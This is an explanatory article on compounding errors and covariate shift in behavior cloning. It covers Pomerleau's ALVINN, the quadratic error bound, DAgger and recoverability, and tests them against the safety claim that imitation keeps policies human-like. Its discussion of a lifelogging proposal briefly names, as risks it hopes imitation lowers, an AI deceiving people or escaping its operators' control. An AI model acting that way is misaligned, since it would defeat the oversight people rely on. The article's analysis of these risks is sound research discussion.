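# Compounding errors and covariate shift in policies that imitate people

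## Copying human behavior, and the claim that it keeps a policy human-like

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by copying recordings of people. It produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Engineers use the method for robots, cars and video games. Its well-known weakness is that a small mistake can carry the policy into a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this growth of mistakes over a run compounding errors. It results from covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use.

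Some writers on AI safety find imitation reassuring because they expect a policy that copies people to keep to human abilities and behave in human ways, even in situations the recordings do not show. Compounding errors and covariate shift are reasons to doubt that this holds in those situations.

### A driver cloned from dashcam recordings

Suppose a company wants a car to drive itself around a city. It hires a driver, mounts a camera behind the windscreen, and logs the steering wheel and pedals many times a second. The state is the car's whole situation at one of those time steps: its position and speed, the ice on the road, the child behind the parked van. The observation is the part of the state that the camera picks up, which may not include the child. A demonstration is the record of one drive, observation and action by turns:

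o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses this notation for recordings of people playing video games, where each o is a screen image and each a is the keyboard and mouse input. Its 8,300 hours of play, at 20 frames a second, contain about 600 million pairs. The horizon T (H in some papers) is the number of time steps in one run. A ten-minute drive recorded at the same rate has a horizon of 12,000.

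In imitation learning, the "expert" is whoever supplies the demonstrations, here the hired driver, and need not be very skilled. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) cloned a game-playing policy from the videos of 818 online creators, some highly skilled and some casual. A policy cloned from such a group need not resemble any one member, so "human-like" has to mean something looser, roughly that the policy's actions fall within the range of what the group did.

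Cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* frames the problem as predicting what action an expert would take in the current state. The network receives a frame and outputs a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the driver took. Formally, training looks for the policy π that minimizes the average of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of frame o and action a. That average covers only the driver's frames and has no term for where the car ends up under the policy's own steering.

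The per-step error, ε, is the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. An ε of one in a thousand describes how well the policy copies the driver in positions where the driver has been, but it puts no limit on the error in an undemonstrated state. An undemonstrated state is one that neither appears in the demonstrations nor is close to one that does, such as the car sitting sideways across two lanes.

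Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes one entry to a competition, notes that cloning breaks this assumption because the agent observes different things in testing than in training, and that people commonly cite this as the method's main limitation. The entry used cloning alone and still placed fifth of ten in the final round, from a field of 40, so the limitation doesn't make the method useless.

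Most dashcam footage has no log of steering and pedals. Developers infer the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates each action from the frames before and after it. If the road swings left across the picture, for example, the driver probably steered right. They train this model on a smaller set of recordings that do include the actions, use it to label the rest, and clone the policy from the labeled footage. Standard Intelligence reports in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that it trained a labeling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. FDM-1, the policy it cloned from part of that video, operates a computer through key presses and mouse movements.

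### Who makes the claim

An unusually complete version of the claim appears in *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a post by the user dev errata on LessWrong, a forum with extensive discussion of AI risk. The author proposes that volunteers wear a body camera during all their waking hours for several years, and that a large model then learn to predict each person's next action from everything their camera has recorded so far. If 1,000 volunteers recorded 14 hours a day for five years, they would produce about 2,917 years of footage, or 25,550 hours each. The author estimates that Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator, was trained on about 200 years of video. Collecting the footage would cost roughly $1.4 million, which covers a $300 recording device for each volunteer, storage at August 2024 prices and $300,000 to run the organization, but not training the model.

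The post favors video over text partly because a finished paragraph omits its writer's edits, inner dialogue and past life, which gives a model little help in reconstructing the thinking behind it. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argues that predicting internet text is harder than being a human, since the text includes experimental results and news that no person could have foreseen. A system that masters the task therefore need not think as people do. The post's author concedes that first-person video does not capture inner thoughts either, but expects it to reflect far more of them than web text does.

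The post then borrows several safety arguments from whole brain emulation, the idea of simulating a particular person's brain from physical measurements. One is that the model's values would be no worse than those of the people it copies. Another is that its intelligence would be at the human level, "at least initially", which would lower the risk that it deceives people, escapes its operators' control or invents something dangerous. A third is that the project could choose to copy people who want to work on AI safety.

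The author also states the main objection. Behavior constrains a model less than a brain scan does, so training may find mental procedures that reproduce the recordings but differ from human thought. Such a model could take undesirable actions in out-of-distribution scenarios (situations unlike its training data). The author writes, "I think the risk here is not too great", reasoning that the video would contain so much information about human cognition that any model performing well on it would have to implement algorithms very similar to the brain's, which would generalize in similar ways.

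The post offers no experiment to support this expectation. It also relies on the amount of footage, although the objection is about its content. Twenty-five million hours of ordinary days would establish fairly precisely what people do on ordinary days, but two models could match all of it equally well and still behave differently in a flood or a riot that few of the volunteers had lived through. One commenter under the post questions the amount too, arguing that most video carries very little information and that a text description could replace some of it. The author does not explain how to extract a list of actions from body-camera footage, which is harder than inferring a key press from a letter that appears on a screen.

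An older post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, suggests recording a group of people in a house as they type responses to images, videos and audio, then learning the group's policy, freezing it, and running many copies at high speed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the narrower claim that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

Developers who train agents on video often discuss human-likeness, by which they mostly mean style of play. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) report "recognizable human-like behavior" from a policy cloned on labeled and unlabeled gameplay. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards such as a game's score and can reach superhuman play in a style often far from the human one. They judged their policy to be at novice level in most of the games it trained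 on by watching it play, because they had not yet built automated scoring. Elefant AI's project page, *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, cites a match in which a later model in the same series switches to its sidearm when it runs out of ammunition. Players of shooting games do this all the time, so the agent most likely copied the habit from its demonstrations.

General Intuition, a company that trains agents on gameplay clips, makes similar statements. According to Naavik's notes on an interview with its chief executive, *Inside General Intuition's Push to Build Embodied AI Agents*, training across many games makes behavior more human-like, but coherence over long horizons is still an unsolved problem. PodRocket's podcast notes, *World Models & General Intuition*, describe models that hide and peek round corners "like real players" and mention a planned move from imitation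 to reinforcement learning. After that move, an argument that assumes pure imitation would no longer apply to the company's agents.

Standard Intelligence departs further from the safety claim. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 30 April 2026, the company says it expects its video-trained models to achieve superhuman performance on general computer tasks. It adds that transformative AI will have to generalize far outside its training data, and that current alignment techniques are not enough to steer a model with human-level learning abilities predictably and safely. One of its investors, Sequoia Capital, writes more warmly in *Standard Intelligence* that FDM-1 finds software bugs by exploring "the way a curious human might". According to the developers' caption for that demonstration, the model finds a bug by exploring as many unique states as possible.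 That is a sensible way to test software, but not obviously how a curious person would explore it.

### Three things the claim can mean

The claim that a cloned policy stays human-like can be about which states the policy reaches, how it acts in unfamiliar states, or how much damage it can cause. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

One version of the claim is that the policy seldom leaves the situations in the recordings. On this view, a cloned driver is safe because it keeps to the lanes, speeds and distances that people kept to. Whether it does so depends on its error rate and on the range of situations in the demonstrations, and human mistakes widen that range. According to TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's founders, people make mistakes on screen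 and visibly fix them, so a model trained on the video picks up a tendency to correct itself. Dashcam footage of drivers who drift onto the verge and steer back would teach a driving policy the same tendency.

The argument that copying people keeps a policy human-like is a good one when the policy makes the same mistakes people make. But a network can also swerve at a shadow that no driver would notice, and the recordings then contain no recovery for it to copy. Developers sometimes also remove some of the recorded behavior. Magne and colleagues found that a model trained on all their raw footage predicted "no action" too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something in at least half of the time steps, which left 55% of the data. The filter is reasonable, but people also wait, and the policy trained on fewer examples of waiting.

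A stronger version of the claim is that the policy also acts as a person would in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The lifelogging proposal depends on this version. The demonstrations cannot confirm it because they contain no data about those situations, so an experimenter has to put a person in the same situation and compare. Even a close match might not be reassuring. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* worry that people are themselves unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would be too. If the hired driver panics and brakes hard on black ice, a cloned driver that does the same still crashes, even though it has copied a person faithfully.

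One can also claim only that the harm a policy can do is limited, even if it doesn't behave like a person. A car driven by a cloned policy that stops whenever its camera image looks strange doesn't drive like a person, but the sudden stop hurts nobody on a quiet street and can kill on a motorway. So the limit depends on what the policy controls and what kind of harm is at issue. A reply in the same comment thread argues that small or moderate errors in copying human values "don't seem world-ending", because complete indifference to human life would be an extreme mistake for a model of a human to make. That may well be right about the end of the world, but smaller errors could still cause many car crashes. The post itself lists speed and number of copies among the advantages of imitation, and limiting the harm one copy can do doesn't limit the total harm a million copies can do.

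### Two ways into an undemonstrated state

The cloned car's own mistakes can put it in situations missing from its training data. The streets haven't changed since the hired driver drove them, but the policy turns a little late and finishes the corner near the kerb, at an angle the driver never had. A perfect copy of the driver, starting from the same places, would not end up there. The policy can make a mistake at every time step, so the risk grows with the horizon.

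A policy can also meet unfamiliar situations because the world has changed since the recordings. The city builds a roundabout, or the company recorded only in summer and now it snows. Even a perfect copy of the human driver would face such changes, perhaps in the first second of the drive, and the length of the run has little effect on whether it does. A human driver would face them too and would usually cope, so it is easy to compare the policy with a person by having both drive the same roundabout. A change in the world can also lead the policy to make errors that create further unfamiliar situations, as when the new roundabout causes a steering error that puts the car on the central island.

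Developers of video-trained agents have run into mundane differences between training and use that the agents' own actions did not cause. Yue and colleagues found a significant mismatch of this kind. Their training video was compressed while live play was not, and the two settings resized images with different functions. They randomized the compression quality during training and used one resizing function throughout. Standard Intelligence faced a delay between a screen image and the model's response, and observed that "the model has never seen lag before". Its engineers cut the round trip to 11 milliseconds. Both teams removed the unfamiliar condition or added it to the training data, and did not rely on the policy to respond to it as a person would.

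The more impressive demonstrations need careful interpretation for the same reason. FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco, a task very different from screen recordings, but only after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) on just under an hour of driving data. Before fine-tuning, it chose correctly among left, right and no action about half the time. The drive therefore tested a task for which it had already seen demonstrations, though few of them. Magne and colleagues report a result closer to true novelty. Some of their test games generate new levels for every playthrough, and their policy did about as well in those as in games with fixed layouts that it might have memorized. They conclude that it can "adapt to unseen scenarios". They ran each task five times and measured whether the policy completed it. A policy can complete a task in a way no player would,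 so the result suggests that the policy can handle new levels of familiar kinds of game but doesn't show whether it played them as people do.

The lifelogging post describes models being "put in" out-of-distribution scenarios, which fits the roundabout and snow examples. It does not discuss models that reach such scenarios through their own accumulated small errors.

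## How one small mistake leads to many

A program that sorts photographs can mislabel one picture without changing the next. Supervised learning theory relies on this when it treats all examples as independent samples. A driving policy violates the assumption because each action affects what it sees next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame shows the road from that position, and the policy has to choose its next action based on that view.

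Errors can compound even when nothing is wrong with the recordings. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* that when an expert supplies many separate runs, a given step of each run, say step 500, is an independent sample of where the expert is at that step. Ordinary learning theory can therefore estimate how often a cloned policy would disagree with the hired driver at step 500 of the driver's own trips, but not at step 500 of a trip the policy has steered since step 1.

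Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write π* for the expert's policy and d_π for the average distribution of states over a run in which policy π chooses the actions. Cloning minimizes the policy's error on d_π*, but its performance depends on its error on d_π. Engineers can't calculate d_π beforehand because they don't know exactly how the world responds to each action. They have to run the policy and observe which states it reaches, and every change to the policy also changes d_π.

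*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear regression trained to predict a person's steering angle from the screen image as they drove around a video-game track. Its error on held-out frames was close to its training error, so it had not merely memorized the data. But when it drove, it failed three or four times a lap, and it kept failing several times a lap no matter how much of the person's driving it trained on. Bagnell attributes this to compounding errors. More laps by the same careful driver do little to prevent them, because they mostly add images of the center of the road. Collecting images of every possible road position isn't practical either, since there are too many, and a simple model may be unable to fit them all.

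### Pomerleau's van

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, when neural-network driving was new. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), used a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a direction of travel. He trained it on simulated road images, and a simulator can draw the road from any position, including bad ones. *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the system, reported that the network could follow real roads under certain conditions.

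Pomerleau then switched to training the network on a human driver's reactions. He reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it learned to drive the university's Navlab, a modified Chevy van, in under five minutes. He trained it for paved and unpaved single-lane roads and for multi-lane roads with and without lines.

Five minutes of good driving contain almost no images of a van pointing at the verge or examples of steering back. Pomerleau recognized this and created the missing examples in software, so the driver never had to swerve on purpose. The software shifted and rotated the camera images to make the van appear to one side of its real position or at an angle to the road, and it changed the steering label to one that would bring the van back. Bagnell lists such synthetic data among Pomerleau's remedies, along with online learning (updating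 the network as new data arrive) and an emphasis on hard examples.

With this trick, ALVINN learned recoveries that its driver had never performed. The trick works well for a van on a road, where simple geometry gives a sensible correction for each displaced image. It is much harder to apply to a cluttered kitchen or a computer desktop, where moving the picture sideways doesn't produce a plausible mistake and no formula gives the correction.

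### The quadratic bound

About twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for a cloned policy worsens with the square of the horizon. Their theorem is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the horizon, π the cloned policy and π* the expert's.
- C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, on any scale from 0 to 1. It does not appear in the inequality, but J depends on it.
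- J(π) is the expected total cost of a run of T steps in which π chooses every action, and J(π*) is the same total for the expert.
- ε is the per-step error, measured in states drawn from d_π*.

The theorem holds for every C between 0 and 1, so it applies even when the costs are unknown. If C is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, J counts wrong actions.

*Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University, gives a proof for the case where the error is the same at every step. The version below lets the error vary between steps. Here ε_t is the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t of a run in which the expert chooses the actions, so ε is the average of ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T.

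1. Take all the runs in which the policy acts, and stop them at step t. In some of them the policy has matched the expert at every earlier step. Those runs are in states that the expert would have reached too, since nothing has yet gone differently.
2. In the matching runs, the policy can cost more than the expert at step t only if it picks a different action at that step, and then by at most 1. The chance of matching until step t and differing there is at most ε_t. So these runs contribute no more than the expert's expected cost at step t, plus ε_t.
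3. In the other runs the policy has already made a mistake. The proof assumes the worst about them and charges the maximum cost, 1, for step t.
4. The chance of an earlier mistake is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_{t−1}, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.
5. The policy's expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t. Adding this up over all T steps counts ε₁ T times, ε₂ T − 1 times, and so on down to ε_T, which it counts once. No term appears more than T times, so the total is at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets is Tε, which makes the total T²ε.

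Syed and Schapire, who worked on the problem at the same time, have a shorter argument for the quadratic bound. A run has T steps, so at most a fraction Tε of runs contain a mistake, and each of those runs can lose at most T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε again. One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

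### Cases as bad as the bound allows

This upper bound is exact in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell showed this with a small example, which Sokolov sets out in full. The example has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every run starts in s₀. The expert picks a₁ there, moves to s₁, and stays in s₁ by picking a₂ for the rest of the run. The expert would pick a₁ in s₂ but never goes there, so the demonstrations contain no example of that choice.

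The cloned policy picks a₁ in s₀ with probability 1 − εT and a₂ otherwise. In the other two states it always picks a₂. The expert spends only one step in T in s₀, so the policy's average error on the demonstrations is εT × 1/T = ε, and cloning could easily have produced it. When the policy runs by itself, it goes to s₂ on the first step with probability εT and is wrong at all T steps, for a total cost of T. Otherwise its cost is zero. The expected cost is T × εT = T²ε, exactly the bound. The example needs ε to be at most 1/T so that εT is a probability. The cost is this high because the policy concentrates all its error on the first step, where a mistake makes every later step wrong too. If the error is the same at every step, the proof's sum comes to εT(T + 1)/2, roughly half as much.

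Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth some years earlier in a sequence prediction problem. A program must predict T labels, each 0 or 1, basing each prediction partly on the previous label. In training it gets the correct previous label, but in use it gets its own previous prediction. Suppose the correct labels are all the same, and the program has learned to repeat the previous label but flips it by mistake with probability ε. After one flip, its predictions stay wrong until another flip corrects them.

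If w_t is the probability that the label is wrong after t predictions, then w_t = ε + (1 − 2ε)w_{t−1}. Starting from a correct label, this gives w_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. The sum over T predictions is Kääriäinen's count of expected mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For small ε this is close to εT(T + 1)/2, so the number of mistakes grows with the square of T, even though a second mistake can cancel the first. In very long sequences the share of wrong labels approaches one half. Machine translation systems have used the same training scheme, in which the model sees the correct previous word during training but has to continue from its own words when it translates. Researchers call the resulting weakness exposure bias, and Sokolov mentions a hypothesis that it causes some of the text these systems make up.

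These examples settle the question for behavior cloning, but other ways of learning from demonstrations may do better. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that error grows more slowly for a learner that knows exactly how each action changes the state.

### One minute at 20 actions a second

Suppose a cloned policy acts 20 times a second for one minute, so T = 1,200, and has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. The chance that it gets through the minute without a mistake is 0.999^1200, or about 30 percent. If it can never recover from a mistake, every step from the first mistake onwards is off course, and the expected number of such steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999^t for t = 1 to 1,200. That is about 500 steps, or 25 seconds of the minute. If it recovers from each mistake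 immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is only 1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2.

The table compares these figures with those for a policy that is a hundred times more accurate, and then with those for that more accurate policy on a ten-minute run. The last four columns show the number of wrong steps.

| Per-step error | Length of run | Chance of no mistake | Bound (T²ε) | No mistake can be undone | Kääriäinen's count | Each mistake undone at once |
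|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 minute (1,200 steps) | 30% | 1,440 | 502 | 373 | 1.2 |
| 0.00001 | 1 minute (1,200 steps) | 98.8% | 14.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.00001 | 10 minutes (12,000 steps) | 88.7% | 1,440 | 692 | 666 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the bound is larger than the number of steps in the run, so it gives an engineer no useful information. In the second row, it is 14.4, about twice the 7.2 wrong steps the policy would make if a mistake were equally likely at every step and the policy never recovered from it. Such a mistake happens, on average, halfway through the run, so only the second half is lost.

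The average of 7.2 wrong steps is a little misleading, because hardly any run has about seven. Almost 99 runs in 100 have none, and the rest have around 600 each, which is half a minute of driving in the wrong place. A tester who watched 50 one-minute runs would have a better than even chance of seeing no mistakes. In the third row, the same policy drives for ten times as long, and the average number of wrong steps rises from 7.2 to 692, almost a hundredfold.

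The gap between 500 wrong steps and 1.2 is so wide that the number of wrong steps following each mistake matters more here than any likely improvement in ε. Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. If each mistake took two seconds to correct, for example, the first policy would spend roughly 48 steps off course. Ross and colleagues have a version of the theorem in which the growth is only linear when the expert could recover easily from any single wrong action, a property called recoverability. But their version measures the error in the states the policy itself reaches. The last column of the table makes a similar assumption, that the policy returns to an error of 0.001 straight after each mistake. There may be no reason to expect this if the demonstrations never show a recovery.

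### What the bound leaves out

The proof assigns a loss of 1 to every step after the first mistake, whatever the policy does in it, so a car that has stopped on the verge could get the same loss as one speeding along the pavement. The theorem therefore supports only one version of the claim that a cloned policy stays human-like. Let C(s, a) be 1 if no person would take action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The expert's total is then zero, and the theorem limits the expected number of actions that no person would take to T²ε per run. At an error of 0.00001, that is a useful limit for a one-minute run. The limit follows entirely from the policy making few mistakes, and it holds whether or not the policy behaves like a person after making one.

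The limit on harm is also weaker than it looks. Costs run from 0 to 1, so the worst possible step counts as 1 however bad it is. Syed and Schapire make the scale explicit by multiplying their bounds by R_max, the largest reward available in a single step. If a collision is a million times worse than drifting over a white line, either the drifting must count as a millionth or the bound must be a million times larger.

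No run can cost more than T in total, so the T²ε bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T. That threshold is one disagreement in 1,200 steps for a one-minute run at 20 actions a second, and one in 12,000 for a ten-minute run. Agents cloned from gameplay or screen recordings are unlikely to match people that closely, because a key press one frame late counts as a disagreement even though nobody would notice it. Above the threshold, the policy may still do well, but its accuracy on recordings guarantees nothing about the run, so someone has to test it. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can go on causing others. The threshold is then easier to meet in tasks where the policy can recover quickly from mistakes.

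The theorem also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, which isn't true of people. Syed and Schapire drop this assumption. Their guarantee for any expert allows a loss of up to 2√ε T² (times R_max), and the square root makes a small error count for much more. For a one-minute run, that guarantee is useful only if the policy disagrees with the recordings less than about once in 5.8 million steps. They also prove a bound for experts who are close to optimal. It is proportional to ε itself but grows with T³, and even for a perfect expert it is useful only below the same threshold. They treat good experts separately because disagreement with a good expert can be harmless. If an optimal expert chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state, a policy that always takes the first one disagrees with the expert half the time and loses nothing. A large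 ε can therefore come from either harmless variation among good drivers or real errors.

Finally, the theorem compares the policy and the expert in the same environment. If the city has built a roundabout since the recordings, an ε measured on the old streets doesn't describe how closely the policy matches a driver on the new ones, so the bound doesn't apply. Even if the city hasn't changed, an engineer who wants to know how often the policy is wrong in the states its own mistakes lead to has to run it and ask a person what they would have done in those states. Ross and colleagues later based their method DAgger on this idea.

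## DAgger: asking the expert about the states the learner reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, runs the policy, asks a person what they would have done in the states it reaches, and trains on the answers. Suppose the cloned policy drives a car around the city while someone sits ready at the brake. Afterwards the hired driver goes through the footage and gives the steering angle they would have chosen in each frame. The engineer adds these frames and answers to the original recordings, retrains the policy on the combined data, and sends the car out again. The training data now includes frames taken too close to the kerb, which the original recordings lacked, along with the driver's steering angle for each.

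### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues give the algorithm below, where π̂_i is the learner's policy in round i, N is the number of rounds, and D is the training data.

1. Start with D empty.
2. Pick any policy as π̂₁.
3. In round i, form the mixture π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At every time step the expert acts with probability β_i and the learner acts otherwise.
4. Run π_i several times for T steps.
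5. For each state these runs visit, record the action the expert would take there, whoever acted at the time.
6. Add the new pairs of states and actions to D.
7. Train π̂_{i+1} on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning, then return to step 3.
8. After N rounds, test all the policies and keep the best one.

DAgger differs from cloning in step 5. The learner's behavior largely determines which states enter the data, but the expert supplies every recorded action.

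The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round plain behavior cloning and the choice in step 2 irrelevant. After that, an engineer can drop β to zero at once or shrink it gradually, for example by halving it each round. A gradual schedule helps because early policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would never see, and some help from the expert keeps those runs useful. The average of β over all rounds must still go to zero, because the finished policy will work alone. Even an expert who acts on one step in a hundred acts about 12 times in a one-minute run of 1,200 steps, and may correct the car's course each time.

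The engineer keeps the earlier data so that training stays stable. If the car keeps drifting to the kerb, that round's data will be mostly pictures of kerbs. A policy trained on that data alone could get worse at driving down the middle of the lane, and would then make different mistakes in the next round. Because D holds the data from every round, the twentieth round supplies only a twentieth of it, so the policy changes less and less from one round to the next.

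### No-regret learning

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, a branch of learning theory. In each round, the learner commits to a policy before seeing that round's test cases, which an opponent may have chosen. Its loss for the round is the policy's average error on those cases. The average regret after N rounds, γ_N, is the learner's average loss minus that of the best single policy chosen with all the test cases known. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the test cases are.

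One such algorithm is Follow-The-Leader, which in each round uses the policy that would have done best over all previous rounds. Training on all of D does this. Follow-The-Leader has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that the loss is bowl-shaped and one more batch of data can move its lowest point only a little.

Ross and colleagues let the learner's own behavior play the part of the opponent. With β at zero, the test cases in round i are the states that π̂_i reaches when it runs, so the learner pays for its error in its own states. That is the quantity that cloning leaves uncontrolled. The rest of the argument is short:

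1. Let ε_N be the average error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the states from all N rounds.
2. By the definition of regret, the learner's policies have an average error in their own states of at most ε_N + γ_N.
3. The smallest of several numbers is never larger than their average. At least one of the N policies therefore has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N in the states it reaches itself.
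4. For strongly convex losses γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. If N is about as large as T, the regret adds only a constant number of mistakes to a run of T steps.

The guarantee applies to at least one policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last, so step 8 of the algorithm tests them all. If β is not zero, the proof adds a penalty for every round in which the expert's help could have changed the states visited. That penalty starts to shrink once β drops below 1/T. With T = 1,200 and β halving every round, this happens in round 12.

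ε_N is a different number from the ε of behavior cloning, and it can be much larger. One policy has to fit the expert's answers in the middle of the road and at the kerb, and a simple model may manage only the former. The convexity condition is also a real restriction, because the training loss of a deep neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not strictly apply to most of the robots described below. Nor does anyone run 1,200 rounds to train a policy for one minute of driving. The proof explains why the method ought to work, but an engineer can't use it to certify a particular car.

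### Recoverability

Few errors in the policy's own states do not guarantee a good run, since one error may be fatal. Ross and colleagues handle this with the number u. Take any state the policy can reach and any action available there. Let the policy take that action once, and let the expert finish the run. The total cost will exceed what the expert would have paid from the same state by some amount, and u is an upper limit on that amount. It measures recoverability: the smaller u is, the more easily an expert can make good a single wrong action. If ε is the policy's error in its own states, then

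J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. The cost is J(π*) when t = 0 and J(π) when t = T. Raising t by one changes who acts at only one step. If the policy and the expert would act differently there, the cost rises by at most u, so the expected increase is at most u times the policy's probability of error at that step. Over all T steps, these increases add up to at most uTε. For DAgger, the bound becomes J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant, provided the number of rounds is on the order of uT.

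For the same one-minute run of 1,200 steps, with an error of 0.001 now measured in the policy's own states, the bound is 1.2 if u is 1. If a driver would need two seconds to correct a mistake, u is about 40 and the bound is 48. If nobody can correct it, u is 1,200 and the bound is 1,440, the same useless figure as for the plain clone.

So the benefit depends on the task. On a wide, empty street, a driver can correct almost any slip in a second or two. On black ice or at the edge of a cliff, even the best driver may not be able to, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. More data does not change u, which depends on the physics and the expert's skill. The definition of u covers the worst available action in every state the policy can reach, so the possibility of one hard swerve on a motorway bridge is enough to push u close to T. But the proof uses only the actions the policy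 takes, so a policy that never swerves can do much better than the bound suggests.

If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because an expert who takes over does not disagree with themselves. The same holds if the cost counts actions that no person would take. DAgger therefore limits the expected number of such actions to Tε_N plus a constant, whereas the bound for cloning grows with T². This strengthens the claim that a cloned policy stays human-like, even after its own mistakes. The guarantee depends on asking a person about the states that follow those mistakes. It also holds only in the environment where the policy ran during training, so a policy trained on the old streets has no guarantee at the new roundabout.

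DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which can produce a very bad policy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always goes straight, which is very easy to copy, so a learner that only minimizes disagreement might learn to drive off the cliff at once.

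Their remedy, AggreVaTe, collects costs as well as actions. The learner drives until a random moment, tries some action, and hands over to the expert, who finishes the run while the cost is recorded. Training then favors actions after which the expert can finish at low cost. The aim is for the policy's unavoidable errors to do little harm. The method can fail when the expert can do things the learner cannot, which Ross and Bagnell illustrate with a choice of two roads. The expert can drive a short, narrow road between two cliffs, but no policy the learner can represent is able to. The recorded costs still favor the short road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls, though it could have managed the longer, safer one.

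### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the kart moves at a fixed speed and can fall off the edge of a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear model that took the colors of the screen, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 data points, and the person controlled the kart only in the first round.

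As with the clone that Bagnell describes, training on more laps of the person's own driving did not help. SMILe, an earlier method by two of the same researchers that ends up choosing at random among several policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, or about 50 minutes of play. The game makes the task easier by putting a fallen kart back in the center of the track, so a mistake can spoil only a short stretch of the lap.

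In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of each action. The learner saw a grid of cells around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press five times a second. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy trained only on the planner's own play often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of what to do. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but DAgger added the planner's actions for those positions to the training data, and later policies got free.

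The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, with a limit of 60 seconds. After 20 rounds of 5,000 data points, DAgger's policies covered 2,980 units on average when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect the first setting did slightly worse because, without the expert's help, too much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place. Shrinking β by only a tenth each round made learning clearly slower. A rival method, SEARN, was unstable when set to replace its whole policy every round, which supports keeping old data, as DAgger does. Even the best average was only about 70 percent of a stage, though an average human player would find these stages fairly easy.

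In the handwriting task, the model read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trains with the model's own guesses instead, reached 85.5 percent. The gain is modest because the previous letter is only a small part of the input, so errors have little room to compound.

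Only the racing game used a person as the expert. The planner and the transcribed words could supply any number of labels without further human work.

### What it asks of a person

DAgger requires the expert to give an answer for every state the learner visits, which comes to 12,000 answers for a ten-minute drive at 20 steps a second. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that the answers may also be poor, because people steer by watching how the car responds. If β is zero, the expert's wheel does nothing, and they have to guess how hard they would have turned it. If β is above zero, the car follows only some of their commands, which feels like a delay in the controls. People react by overcorrecting, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

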